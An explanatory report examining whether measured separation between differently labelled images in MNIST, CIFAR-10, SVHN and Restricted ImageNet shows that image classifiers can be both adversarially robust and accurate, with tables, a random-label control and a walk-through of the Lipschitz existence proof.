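# Class separation in image datasets as evidence that classifiers can be both robust and accurate

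## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers on labelled pictures until the outputs match the labels. Such networks can be very accurate on new pictures of the same kind, but someone who knows the network can change the label it gives by altering a picture so slightly that people hardly notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described this effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named the altered pictures adversarial examples. In one of their demonstrations, a well-known network gave a series of altered photographs the same label, "ostrich".

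Researchers have since found ways to train networks that resist such changes, but these networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Some concluded that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, pointing out that pictures with different labels differ from each other by much more than the changes that fool networks. This report examines how much that fact proves.

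### Measuring a small change

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them (red, green and blue for each pixel), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Digital images often store only 256 levels per value (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*), so the smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004.

Two measures of the distance between images matter here. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference between any two corresponding values. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If an attacker changes the values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 to 0.23, 0.48 and 0.90, the differences are 0.03, 0.02 and 0, so the ℓ∞ distance is 0.03 and the ℓ2 distance is about 0.036. If the attacker instead shifts all 3,072 values of an image by 0.03, the ℓ∞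 distance is still 0.03, but the ℓ2 distance is about 1.66.

An ℓ∞ limit therefore lets an attacker change every value at once, and Goodfellow and colleagues attribute much of the attacker's power to this. If a classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, shifting one value by 0.03 against a weight of 0.01 changes the score by only 0.0003. If all 3,072 weights have that magnitude, shifting every value by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by about 0.9.

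The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an image, measured in a stated distance. The images within that radius of a picture form a ball around it. The usual ℓ∞ radius for small colour photographs is 8/255 (about 0.031), or eight brightness levels out of 255. Radii in different distances are not directly comparable. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) mostly uses an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, which is a larger number but allows a change of less than one brightness level per value when spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values.

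### Accuracy, robustness and training

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the perturbation radius. For a classifier g, an image x with label y and a radius ε, robust accuracy is the probability that

g(x′) = y for every x′ within distance ε of x.

The unmodified image is itself one of the x′, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

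Nobody can try every x′, because at 8/255 each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels. Researchers usually run an attack, which is a search for a change that produces a wrong label, and report the share of images on which it fails. A failed search does not show that no harmful change exists, so this share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the same network's accuracy fell as the search improved, from 56.1% against a one-step attack to 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

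The definition of robust accuracy treats the original picture's label as the right answer everywhere in the ball. This is a problem if there is a label-changing perturbation, a change within the radius after which people give the image a different label, because the sensible answer then counts as an error. This certainly happens at large radii. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, use a different definition, which compares the classifier's answer with the true label of the changed image. The two definitions agree as long as no change within the radius alters the true label.

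Adversarial training is the standard method for raising robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and L for the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. In practice the procedure takes a batch of training pictures, runs an attack on the current network to find a damaging change for each, adjusts the network to do better on the changed pictures, and repeats with the next batch. For small colour photographs Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps per picture.

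Four datasets recur in the dispute.

- MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in which nearly every pixel is either ink or blank; Yang and colleagues use a radius of 0.1 for it, others 0.3.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with a usual radius of 8/255.
- SVHN holds about 99,000 photographs of digits from house numbers, in ten classes, and Yang and colleagues use the CIFAR-10 radius for it.
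- Restricted ImageNet, which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built from a larger photograph collection, sorts pictures into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects; Yang and colleagues use it at 64 by 64 pixels with a radius of 0.005, barely more than one brightness level.

### The observation that started the dispute

Early results did not suggest a conflict. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly lowered a network's error on unmodified MNIST digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. On CIFAR-10 things went differently. The larger network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training; adversarial training brought robust accuracy up to 45.8% at most and clean accuracy down to 87.3%. Tsipras and colleagues varied the radius on CIFAR-10 and measured both quantities:

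| ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 92.20% | 86.54% | 0.08% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |

A further experiment tested whether the loss of clean accuracy arose because the network never saw unmodified images during training. Making half of each batch unmodified raised clean accuracy at 8/255 to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%. On MNIST at radius 0.1, adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy. So the size of the loss depends a good deal on the dataset and the radius.

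The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks has narrowed but not closed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the best ordinary network has 99.5% clean accuracy. New training methods still target the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026), for example, compares its method with nine others from the preceding five years.

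From results like those in the table, Tsipras and colleagues concluded that the loss may be "an inevitable consequence of the different goals of adversarial robustness and standard generalization". They supported this with an artificial data distribution on which high accuracy provably rules out robustness. Other theorists derived more general limits. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi derived upper bounds on the robustness of every possible classifier, assuming that a smooth mathematical process generates the images. Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives a bound for any classifier that makes some mistakes on a class, under a condition on how the images of that class spread out. The theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier, which the argument from separation implies is possible.

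*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the conflict with a toy example, in which the line from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes is always right, but every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that labels every point positive has 50% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy. Because the classes touch, no classifier does well on both measures.

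### The argument from separation

Yang and colleagues ask whether the classes in real image datasets touch. They answer no, and their argument from there has five steps.

1. In the collected images, any two with different labels lie more than 2ε apart in ℓ∞ distance, leaving aside a few duplicates and faulty pictures.
2. The same holds for the classes themselves, that is, for all the images each class could produce, collected or not.
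3. When classes lie that far apart, a smooth function can separate them.
4. A classifier that takes its label from this function is right on every image and stays right under every change within the perturbation radius.
5. The data therefore do not force the trade-off that researchers observe, and it comes from the methods they use to train networks.

Separation is the smallest distance between two images with different labels. Yang and colleagues call a distribution r-separated if its separation is at least 2r, so that balls of radius r around differently labelled images do not overlap, except possibly at their edges. Without the factor of two in step 1, these balls could overlap. If a cat picture and a dog picture were 0.04 apart, for example, the picture halfway between them would be 0.02 from each, inside both balls of radius 0.031, and a robust classifier would have to label it both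 "cat" and "dog".

Step 2 generalizes from the sample to the data distribution's support, the set of all images the distribution can produce. No measurement on a finite dataset can establish this step, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is an assumption. Their weaker claim is that even if close pairs with different labels exist, they are rare enough not to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those sets should still be possible.

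"Smooth" in step 3 means locally Lipschitz, which means that within a given radius of a point, the function changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. If the multiple is 10, a change of 0.03 in the image can change a score by at most 0.3. A classifier has no adversarial examples within that radius if its scores change this slowly and differ by a wide enough margin at every image. Yang and colleagues prove steps 3 and 4 for any r-separated distribution, but step 5 is an inference about causes. In their view, current methods either fail to make networks smooth enough or generalize poorly from training images to new ones.

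A second argument for the same conclusion does not use pixel distances. People label pictures accurately, and small changes to a picture do not seem to affect how they label it. Prach and Lampert therefore argue that the human visual system is proof that robust and accurate classifiers exist.

### Existing, being representable, being learnable

"Robustness and accuracy are compatible" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

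The weakest claim is that such a classifier exists as a mathematical rule that assigns the right label to every image in every ball. Steps 1 to 4 are meant to establish this claim. The rule in Yang and colleagues' proof uses the distance between an image and the nearest possible member of each class, so applying it would require a complete catalogue of, for example, all possible cat images. Nobody has such a catalogue, but the proof doesn't depend on anyone having one.

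A stronger claim is that a neural network of practical size can represent such a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues cited a classical theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any function arbitrarily closely, given enough units, but the theorem does not establish how many are enough. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that learned well from ordinary pictures gave every picture the same label when trained adversarially, and that larger networks did better. Yang and colleagues treat this stronger claim separately and base their evidence for it on networks that they trained with access to the test images.

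The strongest claim, and the one that matters in practice, is that a training procedure can learn such a classifier from the data and computing power available. Computer scientists routinely distinguish this from the claim that such a classifier exists. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), for example, separates the questions of whether a robust classifier exists, whether an efficient one exists, and whether an algorithm can efficiently learn one. Prach and Lampert accept the argument from human vision but warn that it does not imply that such a classifier can be learned.

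A robust and accurate classifier for a benchmark would not quite refute Tsipras and colleagues, who allowed that one might exist. They added that the best networks might still owe part of their accuracy to features of the data that an attacker can easily manipulate. In that case, robust training would stop the networks from using those features, and accuracy would fall.

Bubeck and colleagues list four explanations for why every known classifier is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists; finding one takes too much data; finding one takes too much computation; or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Steps 1 to 4, if they hold, rule out only the first. Blaming "training methods" in step 5 suggests that a better algorithm can be found, but the classes would be just as separated if finding a robust classifier took more data or computation than anyone could obtain.

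## Measured distances between images with different labels

Anyone with the datasets can check the first step of the argument from separation. Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the closest training image with a different label. The smallest of these distances is the dataset's train-to-train separation. They then measured the distance from each test image to the closest training image with a different label, and the smallest of these is the test-to-train separation. They used an exact search, which cannot miss a closer pair.

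CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, so these searches cover about 1.1 billion pairs of training images with different labels. Pairing its 10,000 test images with training images that have different labels adds another 450 million.

| Dataset | Training images | Test images | ε | 2ε | Train-to-train minimum | Test-to-train minimum | Train-to-train minimum ÷ 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
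| MNIST | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 26,032 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 257,748 | 10,150 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Every minimum exceeds 2ε, so step 1 holds for all four datasets at these radii. Yang and colleagues describe the separation as three to seven times the perturbation radius, but step 1 requires twice the radius, and SVHN exceeds that by the least. Its minimum of 0.094 is 24 brightness levels, so the balls around its closest images with different labels would overlap at any radius above 12/255.

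The margins also depend on the chosen radius. Restricted ImageNet looks exceptionally well separated mainly because its radius is small. At the CIFAR-10 radius, its ratio would drop from 18 to about 2.9. For MNIST, the larger radius of 0.3 that other researchers use would lower the ratio from 3.7 to 1.2.

### The images removed first

Two of the four datasets pass only after some cleaning, without which their separation would be exactly zero. In SVHN, one picture appears twice, labelled "1" in one place and "5" in the other. The closest pair of distinct images in the set, both very noisy, also have the labels "1" and "5", which Yang and colleagues consider a clear mistake. They removed three images in all. In Restricted ImageNet, they set aside three photographs that each appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, along with two very noisy images.

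Deleting the closest pair of images with different labels always raises the minimum distance, so the cleaning could have produced the result. This matters little for exact duplicates, because every classifier gets one of the two labels wrong, whether or not anyone attacks it. Such pairs lower both clean and robust accuracy, so they cannot explain why one falls when the other rises.

The noisy SVHN pair is more relevant because a classifier could label two distinct but very close images correctly, but not robustly. A dataset full of such pairs would force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. But this is one pair among more than 73,000 images, and one of its labels is probably wrong. The cleaning is therefore defensible, as long as readers take the result to mean "separated except for a handful of images".

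### Why the distances are so large

The closest pair among a billion is still 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, largely because the ℓ∞ distance depends only on the single value where two images differ most. Two CIFAR-10 images lie within 2ε of each other only if all 3,072 values agree to within about 16 brightness levels. If one value differs greatly, the images are far apart even when the other 3,071 agree.

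If two unrelated photographs had a 90% chance of agreeing this closely at any given value, independently of the others, the chance that they agree at all 3,072 would be 0.9 to the power 3,072, or about 1 in 10^141. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the true chance is much higher, but accidental matches are still extremely rare.

MNIST is the extreme case. The average distance from a training image to the nearest image with a different label is 0.990, out of a maximum of 1. Because MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, moving a digit one pixel to the side turns some blank pixels into ink and puts the moved digit at a distance of nearly 1 from the original. Two sevens in the same handwriting can therefore be as far apart as a seven and a one.

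If the attacker's limit is in ℓ∞, then ℓ∞ is still the right distance for the argument, because whether the balls overlap depends on the ℓ∞ distance between images. But two images can easily be far apart in ℓ∞, and a large separation is only weak evidence that they look different.

### The same search with random labels

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues report a control in which they gave the training and test images new labels at random and repeated both searches. The table gives the mean distance, over all images, to the nearest image with a different label.

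| Dataset and labels | Train-to-train minimum | Train-to-train mean | Test-to-train minimum | Test-to-train mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 0.231 | 0.902 | 0.290 | 0.904 |
| MNIST, real | 0.737 | 0.990 | 0.812 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.125 | 0.476 | 0.098 | 0.475 |
| CIFAR-10, real | 0.212 | 0.479 | 0.220 | 0.479 |
| SVHN, random | 0.012 | 0.259 | 0.102 | 0.271 |
| SVHN, real | 0.094 | 0.264 | 0.110 | 0.274 |
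| Restricted ImageNet, random | 0.000 | 0.485 | 0.000 | 0.483 |
| Restricted ImageNet, real | 0.180 | 0.492 | 0.224 | 0.492 |

Yang and colleagues focus on the minimum distances, which are smaller with random labels than with the real ones in every row. They conclude that images from different classes are much better separated than images from the same class, and that the separation therefore reflects the real classes.

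The means support this only for MNIST. With real labels, the search compares each CIFAR-10 training image with the 45,000 images in the other nine classes, whereas with random labels it compares the image with about 45,000 images from all ten classes, including its own. If an image's nearest neighbours usually came from its own class, the random-label mean would be clearly lower. It is clearly lower on MNIST (0.902 against 0.990), but on CIFAR-10 the difference is 0.003, less than one brightness level, and on SVHN and Restricted ImageNet it is not much bigger. So a typical CIFAR-10 image is hardly any closer to the nearest image of its own class than to the nearest image of another.

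A more serious problem is that MNIST and CIFAR-10 still pass the test when their labels are random. The MNIST minimum distances of 0.231 and 0.290 exceed 0.2, and the CIFAR-10 minimum distances of 0.125 and 0.098 exceed 0.062. So if the randomly labelled training images are all the data, Yang and colleagues' theorem guarantees a classifier that gives each image its random label and keeps that label throughout the ball around it. But because the labels are unrelated to the images, no classifier could expect to be right more than about 10% of the time on new images labelled the same way.

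SVHN and Restricted ImageNet fail with random labels, at least in the train-to-train search, but probably for reasons unrelated to their classes. Yang and colleagues note that Restricted ImageNet contains duplicated pictures, and random labeling often gives the two copies different labels. The minimum distance in SVHN is 0.012, or three brightness levels, so that pair also looks like two copies of one picture.

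Yang and colleagues claim only that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the real data, and the random-label control doesn't contradict that. But in the control, step 1 of their argument is true and step 2 is false. When labels are random, any image can have any label, so the classes overlap completely in the distribution, yet the sample still looks well separated. The measured distances alone therefore can't show whether the classes are separated in the distribution.

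### Two copies of one photograph

Near-duplicates also support this point. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) looked for CIFAR-10 test images that also appear, possibly altered, in the training set. They trained a small network on the dataset and used its internal features, rather than raw pixels, to find the closest training image for each test image. One person then inspected the pairs in order of distance, stopping after twenty unrelated pairs in a row.

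They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate inside the test set, together 3.25% of the test images. They also cite an earlier count of 8%. None were exact copies. Most came from the same shot but were processed differently, with changes such as a shift in colour, a small displacement or a change of scale.

In the random-label control, the two members of a pair get different labels about nine times out of ten, so the search from test to training images must have included roughly 257 of the 286 pairs. The smallest distance in that search was 0.098, well above 2ε, so two versions of the same photograph usually count as separated by the standard of step 1.

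The minima for CIFAR-10 probably fall when labels are random because the search then includes pairs of copies, so the drop is little evidence of how cats differ from dogs in general. The ℓ∞ search is also a weak detector of labelling errors. If the dataset contained a copy of a cat photograph, shifted by a pixel and labelled "dog", the two images could easily be more than 0.212 apart, and nobody would notice the error from the table.

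Near-duplicates also slightly inflate reported accuracy. One network that Barz and Denzler trained made no mistakes on the CIFAR-10 test images with copies in the training set, but had an error of 5.3% on the whole test set. When they replaced the duplicates with new images, the average error of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points. *Training on test data* (2019) reports that a similar clean-up of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, removed 5.98% of the test images.

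### From the sample to every possible image

The theorem requires the supports to be separated, and Yang and colleagues say that their measurements on real data "do not imply perfect distributional accuracy and robustness". One can work out how rare close pairs must be, given that none turned up in the test sets.

None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 2ε of a training image with a different label. If 0.03% or more of new images from the same source did, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 independent draws would be at most 5%, because 0.9997 to the power 10,000 is about 0.05. So one can be fairly confident that at least 99.97% of new images from that source lie more than 2ε from every training image with a different label.

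That bound is useful, but it concerns distances to 50,000 particular images, not to the support. Suppose that, for every CIFAR-10 image, one trillionth of what the source produces had a different label and lay within 2ε of that image. The expected number of close pairs among the 450 million covered by the test search would be about 0.0005. The search would almost certainly find none, even though the supports would be closer than 2ε at every image. Whether such neighbours would reduce robust accuracy much depends on how much probability they carry, which is the subject of the minimum-error calculations.

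Collecting more images can only lower the minimum distance or leave it unchanged. The table of separations is consistent with this. In all four datasets, the train-to-train search covers more pairs than the test-to-train search and finds a smaller minimum.

How fast the minimum distance falls as images are added depends on the intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent ways the images can vary, which is far smaller than the number of pixel values. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, use the standard result that the average distance from an image to its nearest neighbour among N images shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). The distance between the closest pair in the whole set shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/d), because the number of pairs grows as N² and the share of pairs within a distance t grows as t^d. If two classes overlap,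 the distance between the closest pair across them shrinks at the same rate.

If d were 25, to take an illustrative value, the training set would have to grow by a factor of about 4.7 million, to more than 200 billion images, for the CIFAR-10 minimum to fall from 0.212 to 0.062, a factor of 3.4. With d = 10 it would need about 23 million images, still far more than the 50,000 it has. So even if the classes overlapped, a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 could easily look separated at this radius.

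The calculation gives no reason to think that the classes touch, and it suggests that if they do, close pairs are too rare to meet in practice. The measurement is enough for someone who cares only about robust accuracy on the existing test images, but concluding that cats and dogs are separated in general requires a further argument, probably one about what cats and dogs look like.

### What the proof's classifier becomes on real data

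The proof's classifier needs a complete catalogue of images, which nobody has, so the training set is used instead. The distance to "cat" becomes the distance to the nearest cat in the training set, and the nearest class is the class of the nearest training image. This is the nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the oldest methods in machine learning. Yang and colleagues point out that it coincides with the proof's classifier only when the data are unlimited or the support of each class (the set of all its possible images) is known.

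*On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) helps to show how separation can make a classifier robust on its training set. Suppose that training images with different labels are at least D apart, and that an attacker changes one of these images by less than D/2. The changed image is less than D/2 from the original and more than D/2 from any image with another label, so the 1-nearest-neighbor classifier labels it correctly. The classifier therefore has perfect robust accuracy on the training set against changes of this size. Hagai and Weiss work mainly with ℓ2 distance, but this argument holds for any distance.

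A test image lies some distance A from the nearest training image of its own class and some distance B from the nearest training image of any other class. An attacker who can move the image by up to ε can raise A by at most ε and lower B by at most ε, so a nearest-neighbour classifier is certain to stay correct only if B exceeds A by more than 2ε. Separation ensures that B is large but puts no limit on A. Hagai and Weiss therefore obtain perfect robust accuracy on test images only as the number of training images goes to infinity and A shrinks to zero. Prach and Lampert prove that a finite number is enough, but for images the size of CIFAR-10's and a robust classifier with a margin of 0.1, their formula gives 37 × 10^3,072 training images.

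The random-label control gives a rough idea of how far CIFAR-10 is from that limit. On average, the nearest image of another class is 0.479 away from a test image, and the nearest image in an equally large set of mixed classes is 0.475 away. Including the test image's own class in the search therefore brings the nearest neighbour closer by about one brightness level on average. The guarantee requires a difference of about sixteen levels, which only a small minority of test images can have.

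Nearest-neighbour classification does badly on photographs even without an attacker. *Cs231n Intro To Image Classification*, a set of Stanford course notes, reports an accuracy of about 40% on CIFAR-10. Guessing would give 10%, and the best ordinary networks reach 99.5%. The method works well on handwritten digits. Lecture slides from Columbia University report a test error of 3.09% with ℓ2 distance and under 1% with a distance designed to compare shapes. This fits the control, in which MNIST was the only dataset whose images were clearly closer to their own class.

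*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) reports a similar pattern. Its classifiers compare an image with a limited number of learned reference points per class instead of every training image. On CIFAR-10, they clearly beat plain nearest-neighbour classification but are not competitive with neural networks. The paper attributes this gap to ℓ2 distance being a poor measure of image similarity.

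Nearest-neighbour classification is somewhat robust. Hagai and Weiss split CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST into 135 two-class problems, such as dogs against frogs. Averaged over several kinds of attack, the nearest-neighbour classifier had higher robust accuracy than networks trained with TRADES, a strong form of adversarial training. It also beat almost all of 69 publicly available robust networks on image changes somewhat different from those the networks had trained against.

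These comparisons favour the simpler method in some respects. Telling two classes apart is much easier than choosing among ten. In the example Hagai and Weiss use to show how fragile robust networks are, the attacker also has an ℓ2 radius large enough to contain every change allowed in training. For CIFAR-10 that radius is about 1.74, more than three times the standard radius of 0.5 for ℓ2 tests, so it is not very surprising that networks do worse against this much stronger attacker.

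Separation in pixel space does yield a usable classifier, but it gets most CIFAR-10 photographs wrong. Neural networks must therefore recognise cats by something other than their pixel-by-pixel closeness to other cats. This result is consistent with the proof, since a classifier can exist without being easy to approximate from a sample, but it means that the proof's classifier offers little guidance on how to build a good one.

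### Curated pictures and other kinds of image

The classes in the four datasets may also be unusually well separated. A reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, objected that no real-world data have well-separated classes. The reviewer wrote that most real pictures are not curated, that lighting and lenses vary, and that other objects get in the way. The reviewer also complained that the proof's classifier would need access to all the training data whenever it labelled a picture.

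Yang and colleagues replied that the reviewer had confused separation with tight clustering. Their condition allows pictures within a class to vary by any amount, provided none comes too close to a picture of another class. Dimmer light, for example, makes pictures of turtles more varied but does not turn their pixels into those of a fish picture. They answered the second complaint by saying that they had meant the classifier as a proof of existence, not for practical use. The reviewer raised the paper's score but said the reply had settled only some of the concerns.

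The reply is right about the definition. Varied lighting alone does not threaten separation, and clutter probably increases the distances, given how ℓ∞ behaves. The objection is stronger for ambiguous pictures, such as a distant shape that could be a dog or a cat, or a photograph that contains both. Yang and colleagues accept that some dogs look like cats, but say that such images are mostly absent from standard datasets because those datasets are "quite clean". They also suggest that when classes overlap, one could remove training images until the rest are separated, but this would lower accuracy somewhat, so it amounts to accepting a trade-off for such data.

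CIFAR-10 is clean because Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton filtered its images. They drew them from a collection of 80 million small web images and paid students to check them. The students had to reject any image with more than one prominent object and to treat a wrong inclusion as worse than a wrong exclusion. Pickup trucks, which could pass for either cars or trucks, are in neither class. Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton also removed duplicates by deleting images that were too close together in ℓ2 distance. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured is therefore partly a result of this selection, which excluded some of the pairs most likely to violate it.

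Few measurements exist for other datasets. The February 2025 revision of *OCCAM* (Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan, 2024), which presents a method for sending easy images to classifiers that use less compute, reports that Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, is also separated. But its definition of separation is much weaker. It requires only some positive distance between classes, which any finite dataset has unless it contains the same image under two labels.

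Konz and Mazurowski offer a more informative comparison, between everyday pictures and medical scans. They define the label sharpness of a dataset with two classes as the largest value of

|difference in label| ÷ (ℓ2 distance between the images)

over all pairs in a random sample of 1,000 images. With the labels 0 and 1, this is one divided by the smallest distance between differently labelled images, so a high value means poor separation. They computed it for seven sets of X-ray, CT and MRI images and for four familiar datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Label sharpness was typically about 2.5 times higher for the medical sets, which means that the closest pairs with different labels were about 2.5 times nearer to each other.

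This is because a small tumour changes the label of a breast scan from healthy to cancerous but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A tumour that strongly alters a few pixels produces a small ℓ2 distance but possibly a large ℓ∞ distance, so the medical datasets might still pass the ℓ∞ test that Yang and colleagues used. Konz and Mazurowski did not check whether they do.

To measure how label sharpness relates to attacks, the researchers trained six ordinary networks on each dataset, attacked them with a simple one-step method and recorded how much the loss rose. It generally rose more on datasets with higher label sharpness. The correlation ranged from 0.77 for one network at a radius of 1/255 to 0.18 for another at 8/255. This is some evidence that separation matters for the networks people train in practice, though medical scans differ from everyday photographs in many other ways, and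 there were only eleven datasets.

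## The proof that separated classes allow a robust and accurate classifier

Yang and colleagues prove steps 3 and 4 of the argument from separation as a theorem. Their proof uses the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

### The construction

Write X_i for the set of all images that belong to class i. In this notation, r-separation means that

dist(X_i, X_j) ≥ 2r for every pair of different classes i and j,

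where dist(X_i, X_j) is the smallest distance between an image in X_i and an image in X_j. Now take a function f that gives each image x one score per class. It is L-locally Lipschitz at radius r around x if, for every class i,

|f(x)_i − f(x′)_i| ≤ L · dist(x, x′) for every x′ within distance r of x.

The proof uses a particular f. The score for class i is the distance from the image to the nearest member of that class, divided by r:

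f(x)_i = dist(x, X_i) / r.

The classifier picks the class with the smallest score, which is simply the nearest class. It is robust for the following reasons.

1. The scores change slowly. From x′ one can go back to x and then on to the member of class i nearest to x, so dist(x′, X_i) is at most dist(x′, x) + dist(x, X_i). The same holds with x and x′ swapped. Moving an image therefore changes its distance to any class by at most the distance moved. After division by r, each score changes by at most dist(x, x′)/r, so f is Lipschitz with L = 1/r.
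2. The true class leads by at least 2. An image of class y is itself a member of X_y, so its score for y is 0. Every member of another class is at least 2r away, so every other score is at least 2r/r = 2.
3. A change smaller than r cannot close this gap. It raises the score for y by less than 1 and lowers every other score by less than 1. The score for y stays below 1, the others stay above 1, and the label remains y.

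The proof works for any distance metric and any number of classes, however common each class is. For two classes, Yang and colleagues also give a version that uses a single score, [dist(x, X⁻) − dist(x, X⁺)] / 2r, whose sign gives the predicted label.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an "image" is a single number. Class A consists of 0 and 0.1, and class B consists of 0.5 and 0.6. The closest members of the two classes, 0.1 and 0.5, are 0.4 apart, so r = 0.2. An attacker starts from 0.1 and moves towards class B.

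| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Score for A | Score for B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 2 | A |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.5 | A |
| 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 1.05 | A |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | tie |

When the attacker has moved the input by 0.19, to 0.29, the classifier still outputs A by a small margin. At 0.30, exactly r from the starting point, the scores tie.

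Yang and colleagues state their result for changes up to and including r, but the last inequality in their proof shows only that the wrong class's score is at least as large as the right class's, so the two can tie. No tie-breaking rule can fix this. The point 0.30 lies exactly 0.2 from both 0.1 and 0.5, so any label a classifier gives it is wrong for one of them. The theorem therefore needs either changes strictly smaller than r or a separation strictly greater than 2r. This makes no difference for the four image datasets, whose measured separations all exceed 2ε.

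The guarantee is also limited by the images closest to another class. The input 0 is guaranteed to keep its label if it moves by less than 0.3.

### How much the theorem adds to its premise

When the balls around two differently labelled images overlap, no classifier can be right throughout both, and the tie at 0.30 is the borderline case. No classifier can therefore be perfectly robust beyond half the smallest distance between differently labelled images, and the theorem shows that a classifier can reach this limit. Apart from the tie at the edge, the classes are r-separated exactly when some classifier is perfect at radius r. The theorem is correct, but the argument depends almost entirely on whether real classes are r-separated, and the measured distances are not enough to determine that.

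Lassance, Gripon and colleagues had already stated in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) that nearest-neighbour classifiers are guaranteed to be robust up to half the smallest distance between classes. They also counted pairs of training images from different classes and found that very few lie within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, so they concluded that a robust function compatible with almost all the pairs was theoretically possible.

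A simpler existence proof would give every point in the ball around an image that image's label, without requiring smoothness. The Lipschitz condition is useful because neural networks compute scores that vary continuously. More generally, if the true class leads by m and each score changes by at most L times the distance moved, the label does not change for perturbations smaller than m/(2L). People who train networks can therefore aim for a large m relative to L.

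The condition only has to hold near the data. Lassance and colleagues illustrate this with two training points and a classifier that switches label halfway between them. Its slope is infinite at the switch but zero around each point. They warn against limiting the slope everywhere, because a strict limit would stop a network from fitting training images that lie close together.

### A distribution in which accuracy and robustness conflict

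Tsipras and colleagues proved their trade-off using an artificial distribution in which the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η if the label is +1 or −η if it is −1, where η is a small number.

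With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This moves the centre of the average from +0.03 to −0.03, so its sign is right only about 0.1% of the time.

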